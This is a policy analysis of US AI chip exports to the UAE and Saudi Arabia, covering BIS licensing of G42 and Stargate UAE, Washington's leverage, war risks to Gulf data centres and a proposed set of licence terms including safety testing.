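AI developers need sites with a lot of electricity, and Newsday reports that American communities are turning against large data centres. Gulf states offer cheap energy, and their rulers do not have to win over local voters. However, Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, points out that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Since the campus is planned at 5 GW, current demand would be about 20 GW. The UAE's energy may be cheap, but the country would need to add a great deal of generating capacity to supply the campus.

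Gulf investors also have the capital to build at this scale. This is a weaker argument for exporting chips, since an Emirati fund can pay for a data centre in Texas as well as in Abu Dhabi. The argument is stronger if the UAE will invest in the United States only in return for chips, which is roughly what the two governments agreed in May 2025.

Soliman bases his case for overseas partnerships on a "compute marathon" with China, in which the country with the most computing power will have the most capable AI. A site in Abu Dhabi adds to the American total if developers have chips but nowhere to plug them in. If chips are scarce, the site mostly moves computing power from one country to another. Opposition to data centres in the United States is some evidence that sites are in short supply, which supports Soliman's case, but BIS's conditions for sales to China protect American customers from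 delays, which is evidence that chips are scarce.

Supporters also want to give Gulf states an American alternative to Huawei. Huawei was a weak competitor when the Gulf deals began. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would need about two million of Nvidia's much stronger GB300s. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but Trump still claims that the United States is ten years ahead of China in chipmaking. If he is roughly right, Washington can ask for much more before a Gulf buyer would prefer Chinese chips.

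Soliman hopes that other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia will copy the arrangement as a "plug-and-play" framework. Partly for that reason, he urges the Commerce Department to publish its security and reporting requirements and a standard time between approval and delivery. He is right about both. Companies cannot design data centres to meet requirements they have not seen, and other governments cannot copy them. But the framework contains no known safety condition, so copying it would also spread that gap.

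### The case against access

Just Security argues that control over computing power may prove one of the United States' most valuable geopolitical assets. It accepts that the Gulf's energy and investment are reasons for AI ties, so its objection to the July rule is mainly that the administration got too little in return.

Although the United States wanted the Gulf to depend on American chips, the same analysis predicts that the UAE will gain influence over American AI policy. It does not explain how, but one plausible route is through American companies that come to depend on the Gulf. Once OpenAI serves millions of users from Abu Dhabi, any US decision to punish the UAE could interrupt the service, so OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft would have good reason to lobby against it.

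Access without conditions may not last either. Just Security notes that a change of leadership in Washington or of relationships in the region could put the July decision at risk. G42 and its American partners are building sites that should run for decades, but BIS can withdraw the permission they rely on in a day. Published conditions that both parties in Congress accept would give the companies somewhat less freedom but might be a safer basis for a $30 billion investment.

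### What Washington could still cut off

The argument that dependence on American chips gives Washington influence is convincing for chips that have not yet been delivered. In November 2025 G42 could buy 35,000 chips, at most a tenth of what Stargate UAE needs when complete, so it had a strong reason to do as BIS asked. It had already removed its Huawei equipment because of the threat of being refused chips.

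After delivery the threat is weaker, because a chip does not need BIS's permission to keep running. Suppose Stargate UAE has 400,000 GB300s and BIS then stops all supplies, including spare parts. The chips would fail gradually. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about 9% a year. Many of those chips were probably repaired and used again. Even if 9% failed permanently each year, 300,000 would still be working after three years, more than eight times as many as BIS approved for G42 in 2025.

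The chips would lose their competitive value much faster. If leading developers doubled their computing power every year, a site whose computing power stayed the same would shrink to an eighth of its relative size in three years, even if none of its chips failed. A cut-off therefore threatens a company that wants to train frontier models, but it has little effect on a ministry that reads its citizens' messages or a group that uses existing models for cyberattacks.

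BIS could also make it illegal for suppliers to service chips involved in a violation. Without software updates, the machines would become easier to hack, which would put any valuable model weights on them at risk. OpenAI could withdraw its models within hours, a faster and more precise penalty. But if G42 owned the chips and kept control of the building, it could run an open model instead.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a way to make the threat last. A security module built into each chip would stop it working normally without an up-to-date operating licence. Nvidia publicly opposed such "kill switches" in 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A Gulf government might also refuse to run its hospitals on machines that Washington could switch off. The chips going to the Gulf do not appear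 to have such a module, so officials cannot rely on one.

The July licence-free rule weakens the threat further because G42 keeps receiving chips if officials do nothing. To stop the supply, they must propose removing G42 from the list, win the argument and publish the decision. Under licensing, BIS can hold back chips by not approving an application.

G42 and Core42 return to the old situation on 6 April 2027, when their approval lapses "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The deadline gives Washington influence, but it also gives G42 a reason to take as many chips as it can before then. BIS should therefore settle its terms well before April, while G42 still has most of its chips left to buy.

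### Data centres within missile range

Chips in the Gulf are also exposed to war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. When a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

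In April Iran's armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a possible target. The video showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

The public record shows no successful strike on Stargate UAE itself. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that the companies building the campus took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building. The first 200 MW was due in 2026, but nobody had reported it working by mid-November.

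Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling, according to Reuters. They may build some facilities underground and put those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

All this costs money and time. Just Security describes a model of data centre economics that two of its contributors had published. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data centre, compared with about two years in the United States. The contributors then assumed three effects of the war:

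- a six-month delay in construction
- a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment
- a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending

They consider these assumptions relatively conservative, but returns on a data centre would probably still be lower in the UAE than in the United States.

A rough example suggests that the assumption about delay matters most. At Stargate UAE's planned cost, a 100 MW site would cost $3 billion. Suppose $2 billion of that pays for computing equipment that lasts five years, and $1 billion for everything else. The more expensive construction adds $100 million, and the insurance costs $15 million a year. If the equipment sits in a warehouse for six months, it loses a tenth of its useful life, worth $200 million. The builder could avoid this loss by ordering the equipment later, but would still lose half a year of income. The delay would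 also turn the UAE's two-month lead over the United States into a four-month lag.

Gulf governments may accept lower returns because they want the industry for other reasons, but American investors probably won't. The war could therefore leave Abu Dhabi and Riyadh paying for more of the machines, which would strengthen their claim to decide how to use them.

The attacks also make it harder to keep track of chips. After a strike, an operator could report 500 chips as destroyed, and an inspector would have to search the wreckage to be sure nobody had sold them. Spreading the campus across the country would reduce the damage from any one strike but give BIS many more buildings to visit. Emirati officials would be especially reluctant to let American inspectors into a data center that stores military data inside a mountain.

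### A model set of terms

Licensing with public conditions is the best of the four choices. It preserves the influence the United States has while chips remain undelivered, and it still lets the Gulf states build data centers. The terms below would apply to every large recipient in either country, including American companies, because OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE and terms for G42 alone would not cover them.

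| Term | Who verifies it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| BIS publishes all conditions except details that would help an attacker | Anyone can read them | No approval takes effect until BIS publishes its terms |
| Chips arrive in batches of at most 50,000 | BIS, from suppliers' sales records | BIS holds back the next batch |
| The operator lists every chip and its site, allows location checks, and recounts within 30 days of an attack | An outside auditor, with BIS inspecting samples | Deliveries to the operator stop until it accounts for the missing chips |
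| The operator identifies large customers and their owners | The auditor, from billing records | The operator may not rent chips to new foreign customers |
| A site reaches RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) before it holds frontier model weights | An outside team that attacks the site | The developer removes the weights |
| The developer publishes a safety framework, has each frontier model tested before release and reports serious incidents within 15 days | An assessor that BIS accepts | The developer loses access to new chips and withdraws the model if it still can |
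| Nobody uses the chips for mass surveillance, censorship or tracking dissidents | The operator, from its customer records, and BIS, from complaints made abroad | The agency responsible loses its access, and BIS considers the Entity List |

Delivery in batches makes the other penalties credible. Stargate UAE would need seven to ten batches of 50,000 chips, so BIS would have several chances to respond to a problem before the cluster was complete. BIS could promise a decision within 30 days whenever the auditor's report was clean, to avoid the delays of 2025. That would give the companies much of the certainty Soliman wants for them.

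The safety term needs a clear definition of a frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would be a reasonable starting point. If G42 ran the 35,000 GB300s from its 2025 approval at 40% of their top 8-bit speed, it could reach that threshold in about 17 days.

BIS has tied access to safety before, at least in principle. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the AI Diffusion Rule's purpose as access for those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", although the rule did not require anyone to test a model. BIS could draw some of the testing expertise from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, which evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025.

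The ban on using the chips for repression is the weakest term. An operator can see that a ministry rents 40 chips but may not know that the ministry is using them to search for critics. Even the auditor might not have access to a secret government cloud. The term would still give an American operator a reason to refuse an improper request, and exiles and journalists a published rule to cite. BIS could strengthen it by requiring licences for interior ministries and intelligence agencies but not for hospitals and universities.

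Emirati officials could object that they already have better terms and have done nothing to lose them. That is true of the government agencies and the eight American companies, whose approvals have no end date. G42 has a weaker case because it needs a new decision. Washington could offer something in exchange, such as approval for several years instead of 270 days. The terms would also bind Microsoft and OpenAI, so they would not single out Emirati companies as untrustworthy.

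### What could change before April 2027

BIS could impose most of these terms without a new law. It made the July rule final without public comment, and the same legal exemption would let it amend the rule just as quickly. For Humain, it can attach the terms to the next licence without amending the rule.

G42 has less time. BIS has to decide on an application within 30 days, so G42 would need to apply by about 7 March 2027 to be sure of an answer before its approval lapses. BIS could publish its criteria in January to give the company two months to prepare. BIS is also accepting comments on its remote access rule until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster. Commenters could ask it to require audited customer lists from every large data centre, wherever it is.

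An inventory, a customer list and published conditions could be in place by April, because G42 should already have most of the information. Testing a site against SL4 and choosing an assessor for models would take longer. In the meantime, BIS could renew G42's approval for six months and require the external review of its safety framework that G42 had promised by February 2026.

Democrats will control both houses of the Congress that sits from January 2027, and several of their leaders have already taken up the subject. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference when Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Congress's quickest option is to find out the secret conditions. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence information confidential but entitles the responsible committees to see it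 when their chair or senior minority member asks. A full committee can then publish it if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Democrats would have the votes to do that, and they could summon officials who refused to explain the terms.

New legislation would be slower, because it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The annual defence bill is the most likely route, since presidents rarely veto it. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), the Senate's version was expected in July to include three bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. One, the Chip Security Act, would help with the inventory because it calls for location checks on controlled chips. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries much as it reviews arms sales.

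Congress already reviews large arms sales to both Gulf states, although neither is an adversary. It could require the same notice for any batch of more than 50,000 chips. A bill that Senator Jim Banks (2026) promoted in July has suitable wording, although it concerns sales to "countries of concern". It would ban blanket approvals and require the Commerce Department to certify, before approving certain licences, that the exports would not give unauthorised parties remote access. Congress could add the safety test to that certification and pay for the inspectors. It could also apply the test to frontier developers in the United States, so that OpenAI would have the same duty in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.
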